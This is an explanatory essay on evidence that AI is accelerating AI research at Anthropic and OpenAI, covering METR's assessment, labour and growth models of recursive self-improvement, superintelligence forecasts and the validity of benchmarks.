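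Writing code is only part of research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may share blind spots with the model whose work they rate. If Anthropic used the same method in both months, the increase is more reliable than either percentage.

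Staff surveys give large numbers but are hard to trust. In March 2026, the median estimate among Anthropic's employees was that AI had multiplied their output by four. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions this figure and calls for a third party to run such surveys. METR (2026) had already criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, coarse questions and framing. In an earlier METR experiment, software developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them by about 20%. Inexperience with AI tools explains part of that error, so Anthropic's staff may judge better, but the experiment is a reason to look for evidence beyond surveys.

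OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days (OpenAI, *Research acceleration*, 2026). People still set the priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system.

OpenAI's researchers also write more code and run more experiments than before, but the company expects overall progress to lag behind these measures. The Rundown AI reports that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. It also notes that OpenAI's success charts leave out uncertain outcomes.

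OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) classifies lines of code and numbers of experiments as "outputs", alongside an index of model capability. But when a company uses AI to build its next models, code and experiments are only intermediate products. Producing more of them speeds up the making of successors only if models improve faster as a result, so model capability is the more direct measure.

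### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) takes this more direct approach. METR's team was at the company from August 12 to October 29 and did the work of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen staff interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the data covered unreleased models, though METR did not have unrestricted access to the models themselves.

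The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The commenter dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, gives the recent trend as 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year for the earlier period.

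The result depends on the choice of method and models. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its speed-up, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, but it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

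Unreleased models strengthen the case that the pace has changed, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could reflect a single jump by Anthropic with its Mythos models, with improvement otherwise continuing at the old rate, but the unreleased models fit this account poorly.

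METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration in Anthropic's progress, perhaps 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. On that estimate, if the pace doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but most of its reasons for crediting AI are secret.

METR found that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

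Anthropic's estimates of how much AI is speeding up research have risen over the year. In April, it called the acceleration "well short of" a doubling. Its public risk report in August described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version was less definite. The private report's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

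A factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at that level. The company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained earlier rate, with AI as a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed this threshold by July. On November 10, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

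### Could something else explain the faster pace?

AI progress has sped up before without much help from AI. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began to grow about 90% faster in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning. Coding agents were too weak at the time to explain the speedup.

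In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist argues that this earlier speed-up happened mainly at OpenAI. Anthropic's models show no speed-up in 2024 but one of about the same size, roughly twofold, in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may simply have scaled up the same kind of training later. The figure of 1.4 for all developers fits this explanation, since the industry as a whole would speed up less if one company was partly catching up.

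METR accepts part of this argument. It thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, and credits AI mainly with the pace since then. A single year of noisy scores is too short to separate the explanations, but more time would help. A one-off change in training should lead to a faster but steady pace, whereas help from AI should keep increasing the pace as the models improve.

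dprkay tried fitting different lines to METR's graph. A jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also matches the data well. dprkay accepts that the pace may now be about double, but suspects that it was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026.

Hiring may also have contributed. Of the 11 Anthropic researchers METR quotes, two mention it; one calls it the biggest factor, and the other calls it one of the two biggest. A third prefers an explanation that Anthropic redacted, and METR discloses only that it does not involve AI. These interviews show that people with inside knowledge disagree, but they don't refute METR's estimate of 80%, which allows for other causes.

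### From doubled progress to ten times the labour

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues in three steps that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

**1. Algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast.** Progress depends on effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If each used to double once a year, effective compute doubled twice a year. To raise that to four doublings while computing power still contributes one, algorithms have to contribute three, so they have to improve three times as fast as before. If algorithms had been responsible for two thirds of the earlier progress instead of half, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range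 of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and about AI's share in it.

**2. Labour has to increase by the square of that.** Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so faster thinking alone doesn't speed up discovery in proportion. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

rate of discovery = √labour × √computing power for experiments

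If computing power stays the same, tripling the rate takes nine times as much labour, because √9 = 3. Cotra's range of 2 to 3 times the rate would therefore take 4 to 9 times as much labour.

**3. The easy ideas run out sooner.** Each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. Growth in staff and computing power used to make up for this. At double the pace, researchers use up the easy ideas faster, but the human workforce still grows at about its old rate, so AI has to provide more and more help just to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months, the help needed would have grown perhaps tenfold.

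Cotra compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. It differs from hiring ten times as many people, who would get in each other's way. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain from internal models, which is close to Cotra's estimate but has the usual weaknesses of self-reports.

The squaring in the second step makes the result very sensitive to the starting figure. The table applies the first two steps to the range of METR's estimates. It assumes that algorithms and computing power contributed equally to earlier progress and that AI caused the whole speed-up.

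| Overall pace | Improvement in algorithms | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 7.8 times |
| 2.9 times | 4.8 times | 23 times |

The estimate also depends on how much of the increase is due to AI. In the example with four doublings, two are new. If AI is responsible for 80% of those two, the algorithms would have contributed 1.4 doublings a year without AI and contribute 3 with it. AI then makes them improve about 2.1 times as fast, which requires 4.6 times the labour instead of nine times. Tenfold is therefore nearer the top of the range that METR's central figures support, unless the third step adds a lot.

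Cotra also assumes that if the index's growth rate has doubled, the growth rate of effective compute has doubled too. If Anthropic's recent training has raised benchmark scores more than other abilities, this assumption overstates the labour required. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain and says that a substantially higher or lower figure is plausible.

### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

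Kwa approached the same quantity from the opposite direction, starting with the amount of code. The note gives Kwa's personal view, and others at METR disagree with it. Research also involves thinking, planning experiments and discussing results, so producing eight times as much code with no more of anything else cannot produce eight times as much research. In Kwa's simplest model:

*U* = *M*^β

*M* is the factor by which the amount of code increased, β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI, and *U* is the factor by which their total output increased. With *M* = 8 and β = 0.5, *U* is √8, or about 2.8.

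This model fixes how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work. Kwa therefore tried other assumptions and found that they hardly change the answer:

| How well code can replace other work | Coding speed per hour | Time now spent coding | Total research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| Moderately (the simple model) | 8.0 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| Very well | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

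If code is a poor replacement for other work, researchers spend less time coding and more on that other work, so AI must have made coding extremely fast for them to produce eight times as much code. If code is a good replacement, they spend nearly all their time on it, and a much smaller gain in speed explains the same amount of code.

The true figure could be lower because some of the new code is less valuable. AI may use more lines than a person to do the same thing. In METR's earlier experiment, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, though the estimate is rough. Correcting for this reduces the increase in code from eight times to 4.4 times. If AI also helps less with the most important code, research output increases by a factor of only about 1.8 to 2.1. Researchers may also write programs they wouldn't have bothered with before, or spend time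 coding because it has become more fun.

Kwa's final estimate is about 2.5 times from coding agents alone. Other help from AI could raise this. If AI also made the rest of the work 1.3 times as productive, the simple model's result would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

These figures measure researchers' output, while the pace of the whole company also depends on computing power. To estimate the speedup in research progress, Kwa uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that raises the increase in labour to the power of 0.55. With 2.8 times the labour, research progresses only 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace takes 3.5 times the labour. That is the low end of Cotra's second step, since Cotra's exponent of 0.5 means that doubling the pace takes four times the labour.

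Kwa's 2.5 and Cotra's 10 differ partly because they refer to different times. Kwa used data from the second quarter of 2026, and Anthropic has since reported more than 45 times as much code per engineer. Putting 45 into the simple model gives 6.7, but this result is no longer robust, because Kwa's other assumptions give similar results only for increases near eight. With 45, the same formulas give about 3.7 if code substitutes rather poorly for other work and about 12 if it substitutes rather well. We therefore can no longer tell from code counts alone whether a tenfold increase is realistic.

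### Objections to the evidence

Anthropic had a large financial interest in looking successful, because it published its figures while preparing to sell shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. METR wrote its report at Anthropic's invitation. Salvaggio describes the report as "commissioned" by the company, but Chan and Huamani report that METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

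METR depends on AI companies for access, which is a subtler form of dependence than money. It acknowledges that criticising a company's redactions could affect whether companies give it access again. During the assessment, Anthropic withdrew a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion.

Anthropic's August risk report, however, gave a lower figure than METR did, which a wish to impress investors doesn't explain. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". A company can also have reasons to understate the speed-up, since a high figure meant crossing a threshold in Anthropic's own safety policy. According to Mowshowitz, METR didn't start out expecting this result either. He notes that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

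The redactions are a more serious problem, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said this material could help other developers move faster. Readers can examine the benchmark trend, which gives some support to the claim that Anthropic has sped up, but they have to take on trust the claim that AI caused 80% of the speedup. Even the full evidence might not settle the question, because METR says that much of it had "multiple plausible interpretations".

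Another objection is that the index covers well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Salvaggio argues that gains on such tasks need not extend to research as a whole, citing an experiment in which AI agents worked on research questions from unpublished conference submissions. The scientists who had submitted the papers graded the results. The agents handled the engineering but were poor at choosing hypotheses, using feedback and recognising when to start again.

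METR shares part of this concern and says the acceleration might not extend to messier work. But a company can develop AI faster even if its current AI lacks good research judgement. If AI writes and tests programs quickly, people can spend more of their time deciding what to try. Poor judgement matters more if the company wants to remove the people, because the AI would then have to make those decisions.

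At Anthropic and OpenAI, automatic signals have replaced human judgement for some tasks but not for choosing the direction of research, so the "self" that Salvaggio asks about is each company, including its staff. METR's figures may be right about how fast these companies improve themselves, but they don't show that a model could do it alone. Even the automated researcher that OpenAI hopes to have by March 2028 is meant to work under human supervision.

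## Would the improvement accelerate, level off or stall?

METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before. The pace could keep rising, stay at this higher level or fall back, depending on whether better AI speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of the remaining problems slows it down.

### A simple growth model

Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI and run on a fixed number of chips. Let *A* stand for their efficiency, meaning the amount of research they can do per chip. When *A* doubles, the same chips supply twice as much research labour. But discovery speeds up less than twofold, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's efforts and the next improvement is harder to find. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, combines these effects in an equation from the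 economics of growth, which amounts to this:

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*^*k*, where *k* = λ − β

- **λ** is the return to more research effort. Doubling the labour multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ.
- **β** is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of *A* divides the pace that a given amount of labour can achieve by 2^β.
- ***c*** is a constant that depends on the number of chips and on how productive the researchers are.

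Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(−*k*) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, the later ones go as follows:

| *k* | 2nd doubling | 5th doubling | 10th doubling | Time for all ten (about 1,000-fold growth) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.2 months | 1.5 months | 8 days | 20 months |
| 0 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| −0.5 | 8.5 months | 2 years | 11 years | 37 years |

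When *k* is zero, growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time. When *k* is −0.5, each doubling takes about 41% longer than the last. Progress never stops, but after a few doublings it might look like a stall. When *k* is 0.5, each doubling takes only 71% as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings would fit into a finite period of 6 / (1 − 0.71), or about 20 months.

Because *A* measures efficiency, the model describes a growing workforce of equally able researchers. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and points out that AI could also work on becoming more intelligent, which the model leaves out.

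### Why no real process completes the series

With *k* = 0.5, the 20th doubling would take about six hours and the 40th about 20 seconds. No company could design, train and test a new model that quickly. Ord calls the length of one round of improvement the "generation time", and proves that growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If every round takes at least a day, only about 600 rounds fit into 20 months, and each adds a finite amount.

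Ray Solomonoff described a similar series in 1985. Suppose computers do the research that makes computers faster, and the first doubling of their speed takes two years. They then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the whole series takes four years. But people or machines would still have to build each new generation of chips, which takes time however fast the designers think.

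A minimum generation time doesn't rule out a long period of acceleration. Ord considers it plausible that growth would speed up while AI takes over the slow human steps, become steady but very fast once generations can't get any shorter, and finally flatten out near some ceiling. The ceiling could come from the chips, the type of algorithm or a lack of training data. It could lie far above human ability, but limitations of the starting system could also stop growth early.

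How long a round of improvement takes depends on what is being improved. An agent can rewrite its harness in seconds, but developing a better training method takes months, and a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements soon if everything else stays the same, because they affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. This is a reason to doubt that an agent could reach superintelligence by editing only its harness.

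### Falling research productivity

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) gives the best-known evidence that β is positive. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Maintaining that pace came to require 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each one contributed about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate.

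But *k* can be positive even when research productivity falls. Over roughly four decades, the number of transistors doubled about 20 times, while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or just over four doublings. Each doubling of researchers therefore came with nearly five doublings of transistors. In the growth model, this ratio equals λ/β, and *k* is positive whenever the ratio is above 1. If every doubling of transistors had also doubled the number of researchers, Moore's law would have accelerated. The ratio probably overstates the effect of research, since chipmakers also spent far more on factories. For the US economy as a whole, research effort grew faster than productivity, which implies a ratio below 1.

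In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) makes a broader argument. To leave people far behind, AI would have to keep improving at an accelerating rate over a very wide range of ability, and Thorstad argues that such a strong claim needs strong evidence. Thorstad's reasons for doubt are that ideas get harder to find, a single slow step can hold up everything else, and energy and chips are limited. In addition, exponential growth in computing power has, Thorstad argues, often produced only linear gains in performance, for example in chess.

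The chess example is less convincing than the other points because it depends on the scale used to measure strength. Ord notes that chess ratings are a logarithmic measure of strength. A steady rise in ratings therefore means an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, and neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence. Genewein and colleagues accept that sustained acceleration is a strong assumption and that growth in finite systems usually follows an S-shaped curve. They add that nobody knows at what level the curve would start to flatten for AI research.

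The main reply to Bloom and Thorstad is that AI researchers can multiply much faster than human ones. The number of chip researchers took decades to grow 18-fold, but a company can copy an AI researcher as soon as it has the computing power to run the copy. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) shows that standard economic models generally predict explosive growth once the economy can add labour by reinvesting its output, as it already adds machines.

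However, extra researchers help only if they can divide up the work. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* criticises growth models for assuming that every doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion. If λ falls as the workforce grows, *k* can start out positive and later turn negative. The article still describes a technological explosion as probable.

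### Estimates of the returns

The comparison for Moore's law also works for AI software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which would put the ratio above 1. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* estimates the chance of sustaining an acceleration at about 50% for better software alone, about 65% for better chip technology alone, and about 80% for producing more chips.

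In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) separates two kinds of progress that the simple model combines. Efficiency is the amount of research AI does per unit of computing power on tasks it can already perform. Capability is the share of research tasks it can perform. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, and if only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more tasks. Progress therefore accelerates by itself only if the return to research effort is above 1 for both.

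Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). In simulations that draw values from such ranges, self-sustaining acceleration occurred 49% of the time. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency is improving, and existing estimates of this differ tenfold. Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

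In the simple model, this uncertainty affects whether improvement speeds up or slows down. If λ is 0.5, an efficiency return of 1.07 means each doubling takes only about 2% less time than the last, which would be hard to distinguish from steady growth. With a return of 2.52, each doubling takes 19% less time, and with a return of 0.45, it takes 53% more.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) measure the loop differently, by how much each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises the productivity of AI research. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each point raised productivity by at least 15%, which would double it every five points. Based on the speed-ups that engineers report, they estimate the actual figure at about 9%, or a doubling every eight points. The loop was therefore not yet self-sustaining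 in September 2026, but it was getting stronger.

Even the tenfold increase in research labour that Cotra later inferred from METR's report doesn't clearly reach that threshold. If it happened over the year in which Anthropic's version of the index rose 29 points, it amounts to about 8% per point. But the two indexes may use different scales, and the recent figure would be higher if most of the increase came in the last few months.

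Progress can be fast without being self-sustaining. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, explains this with a reproduction number like the one for epidemics:

R = χ × *a* / σ

*a* is how much a small gain in capability could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the share of this benefit that makes it through testing and into the next model, and σ is how much harder the gain makes further progress. Suppose a gain could raise productivity by 6%, three quarters of the benefit reaches the next model, and further progress becomes 5% harder. R is then 0.75 × 6 / 5 = 0.9, so the effect of each gain fades over successive models. In Burtsev's model, hiring more people or buying more chips can speed up progress without changing R. A period of amplification can end when the remaining problems become too hard. But companies that learn from each other can amplify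 one another's gains even if R is below 1 at each company.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend the analysis from AI companies to the economy. Advances in one field of research help other fields, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the combined effect outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. As with the 20-month series, real growth would depart from the model before then, but the simulation shows that a little automation in other sectors can make a large difference. The economists Trammell and Korinek, reviewing the literature, conclude more cautiously that automating research would speed up an economic transformation but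 might not cause one unless machines also take over production.

### Would faster researchers have to wait for chips?

Tadepalli's 49% leaves out an important obstacle, the time and computing power that AI researchers need to test their ideas by training models. If a training run takes a week, a researcher who thinks a hundred times faster still has to wait a week for the result. More researchers could propose more experiments, but they would have to share the same chips.

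How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists often describe such relationships with this formula:

pace of research = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × computing power^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The higher ρ is, the more easily one input replaces the other. As ρ approaches zero, the formula approaches the square-root formula that Cotra used. The table shows how much the pace increases if labour grows and computing power for experiments stays the same.

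| How well labour replaces experiments | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly (ρ = −1) | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |
| Moderately (ρ close to 0) | 3.2 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| Well (ρ = ½) | 4.3 times | 30 times | 266 times |

If labour is a poor replacement for chips, even unlimited labour can at most double the pace, and a software-based intelligence explosion is impossible without more chips. If labour is a good replacement, the fixed number of chips hardly matters.

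Better researchers can save computing power by choosing more informative experiments, testing ideas on small models and stopping hopeless runs early. More efficient algorithms also let the same chips run more experiments. But some improvements may only work, or only become visible, in very large models. In that case researchers can't find them by running many small tests.

The historical data don't settle the question. Whitfill and Wu (2025) fitted two versions of such a formula to data from four AI companies. Labour replaced computing power well in one version, but poorly in the version that accounted for experiments having to grow along with the largest models.

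Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the recent speedup in Anthropic's progress counts against the most extreme version of the compute objection, because training compute did not grow any faster than before. The speedup doesn't count against a more moderate version, in which a shortage of computing power stops progress from accelerating once it reaches several times today's pace. Davidson considers an intelligence explosion more likely than he did before but concludes that "it could still go either way".

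Even that clue is uncertain, because METR ruled out faster growth only in computing power for training, not for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that Anthropic very probably increased its computing power for experiments, since more productive researchers can make better use of it. According to one model that Tadepalli cites, doubling the growth of computing power for experiments would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast without any additional help from AI. If Anthropic did increase it, the company's speed-up is weaker evidence that AI labour can replace experiments.

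A shortage of chips would delay an acceleration rather than rule it out, because AI can also help to design and produce chips. Designing and producing chips is much slower than changing software, so an acceleration that depends on it would probably take years rather than months.

### Superintelligence through many copies

AI might become superintelligent even if its improvement doesn't accelerate, provided companies can run enough human-level systems together. Genewein and colleagues discuss this as one of four routes from AGI to ASI. The other three are larger models, new kinds of AI and recursive improvement.

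They estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. They multiply factors of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better algorithms, then round the result, 11.25, down to 10. At that rate, effective compute would grow by a factor of 10 billion in ten years. For each AI instance that companies can run today, they could then run 10 billion, which is more than the number of people alive.

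Even if spending stopped growing, better hardware and algorithms would cut the cost of a given amount of AI work to about a quarter each year. A budget that pays for 1,000 human-level agents would pay for about a million after five years (4⁵ = 1,024). Genewein and colleagues define ASI as outperforming groups of tens of thousands of experts, so a million agents might qualify if they were good enough and worked together well.

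It is uncertain whether a large number of agents can make up for a lack of ability. Simple growth models imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli, in a paper on efficiency and capability, finds this implausible. What a million agents could achieve would therefore depend heavily on whether each is as able as a median person or an outstanding scientist. Genewein and colleagues also note that more advanced AI may need much more computing power per instance, which would reduce the number of copies that could run.

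### When would superintelligence follow?

METR's report led many forecasters to expect superintelligence sooner. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reports that experts now think it may arrive as soon as 2027. Cotra wrote on November 6 that if the acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". In the growth model, that extrapolation assumes that *k* is clearly positive and stays positive until superintelligence.

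Four days later, the AI Futures Project published its latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's figures that AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher, which can fully automate AI research, to arrive in 2027. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much. The group reserves "superintelligence" for a higher level, but AI this capable would already count as ASI under many other definitions.

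They used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent pace of progress, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the speed-up that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how far Anthropic has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much each index point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
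| Use the runs of their main model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The dates agree fairly well, but their agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the methods rely on much of the same evidence about one company, Anthropic. Several of the dates are too early if METR is wrong about what caused Anthropic's speed-up, or if Anthropic's staff overestimate how much AI helps them.

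The group's forecasts have also changed quickly. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland's forecast had moved by a similar amount. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only slight changes. Even the most aggressive version of the group's model then gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. The group hasn't found a firm explanation for why the model was wrong, so its predictions for 2027 could be wrong in either direction.

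Other forecasts are less extreme. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Some people at AI companies have made forecasts only about automated research. According to Lermen (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects a fully automated research system by 2028, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark sees a 60% chance of AI research without human involvement by the end of 2028.

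Tadepalli considers superintelligence in 2027 unlikely and doubts that AI has sped up Anthropic's researchers as much as the staff reports suggest. If AI made every researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should be willing to lose 98% of its researchers rather than its best models. OpenAI asked its own researchers how much of their team's staff they would give up to use the latest models instead of GPT-5.2, and the median answer was 40%. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. The speed-up compared with having no AI must be larger, because GPT-5.2 was already useful for research.

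Tadepalli also points to Google DeepMind, whose Gemini 4 models have caught up with its rivals' on many benchmarks, although its research appears to be less automated than Anthropic's. If AI assistance already determined who leads, the company that uses it most should be pulling ahead. However, a company could have a lead in unreleased models that the public can't see.

The most important disagreement is about what happens after AI can do AI research. The AI Futures Project's model treats the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats experts in every field as more progress of the same kind. Tadepalli replies that METR's report contains no evidence about this step, and that the step may require data from outside AI research, which is slow to collect. Anthropic makes a similar point in a passage quoted in Conitzer's *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026): "More intelligence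 can't learn what a drug does over decades of use".

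## Do benchmark gains point to open-ended general intelligence?

Forecasts that AI will outperform experts first in AI research and then in every other field usually rely on rising scores on tests of mathematics, programming, science and abstract puzzles. The reasoning is that if one general ability is behind these gains, it should keep improving and eventually pass the human level everywhere, including at work that nobody has tested. Critics dispute both the inference from many scores to a common ability and the inference from the tested tasks to all the others.

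### What "open-ended" means

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, call a system open-ended if an observer finds its output both novel and learnable. The output is a series of artefacts, such as theorems, aircraft designs or games of Go. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the error the observer can expect when predicting artefact number *T* after studying the first *t*. The two conditions are then:

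- **Novelty:** whatever the observer has studied so far, some later artefact is always harder to predict. For every *t* and *T* there is a later *T*′ with ℓ(*t*, *T*′) > ℓ(*t*, *T*).
- **Learnability:** studying more of the series makes the artefacts still to come easier to predict. If *t* < *t*′ < *T*, then ℓ(*t*′, *T*) < ℓ(*t*, *T*).

Anyone who understands a clock can predict all its later readings, so it isn't novel. A screen of random noise isn't learnable, because past frames don't help predict the next one. Science has so far been both novel and learnable. A physicist in 1700 could not have predicted quantum mechanics, but a student who works through the physics in between can understand it.

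Hughes and colleagues consider AlphaGo, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, open-ended within that one game. They argue that a language model trained on a fixed collection of data is not open-ended, because a patient observer would eventually stop being surprised by its output. They also argue that superhuman AI will have to be open-ended.

Benchmarks are poorly suited to detecting this quality. They contain a fixed number of tasks, and their designers usually know the answers, so a system could get a perfect score without producing anything its observers didn't expect.

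### Does a test measure the ability it is named after?

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A set of word problems meant to test reasoning may also test reading, arithmetic or familiarity with textbook problems, so a higher score could come from any of these.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences with the help of 29 experts. Only about 16% came with statistical tests for comparing models, so readers often couldn't tell whether a small lead was due to chance. Around half were meant to measure something abstract, such as reasoning, without defining it clearly.

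Another problem is that test questions end up on the internet and then in training data. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wrote about a thousand new problems that closely matched GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Some models did up to 8 percentage points worse on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. The leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets, so leaks did not explain their high scores.

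Testing a model on new questions can't reveal every kind of tuning to a benchmark. A developer can train a model on thousands of tasks in the benchmark's style without seeing the real questions, and the model will then also do well on new questions in that style. Its score reflects a real skill, but perhaps a narrower one than the benchmark's name implies.

A common argument is that a model that improves on dozens of benchmarks has probably improved at something more general, because different benchmarks have different flaws. This is a good reason to doubt that leaked questions or the quirks of single tests explain the gains. It is a weaker reason to rule out flaws that most benchmarks share, such as consisting almost entirely of clearly stated tasks that are easy to score.

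### Success on tests and success at work

Two studies from autumn 2025 show how much the choice of tasks matters. In OpenAI's *GDPval*, professionals from 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, with full instructions and any files needed. In blind comparisons, other experts rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than a professional's in just under half of cases.

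The *Remote Labor Index*, by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, tested AI agents on 240 complete projects that freelancers had been paid to do, including video production, architecture and game development. The best agent produced work that a client would accept in 2.5% of them. These projects were longer than the GDPval tasks and relied more on images and sound, so the difference is only partly due to clear instructions. But someone who saw only the GDPval results would have greatly overestimated how much freelance work AI could take over.

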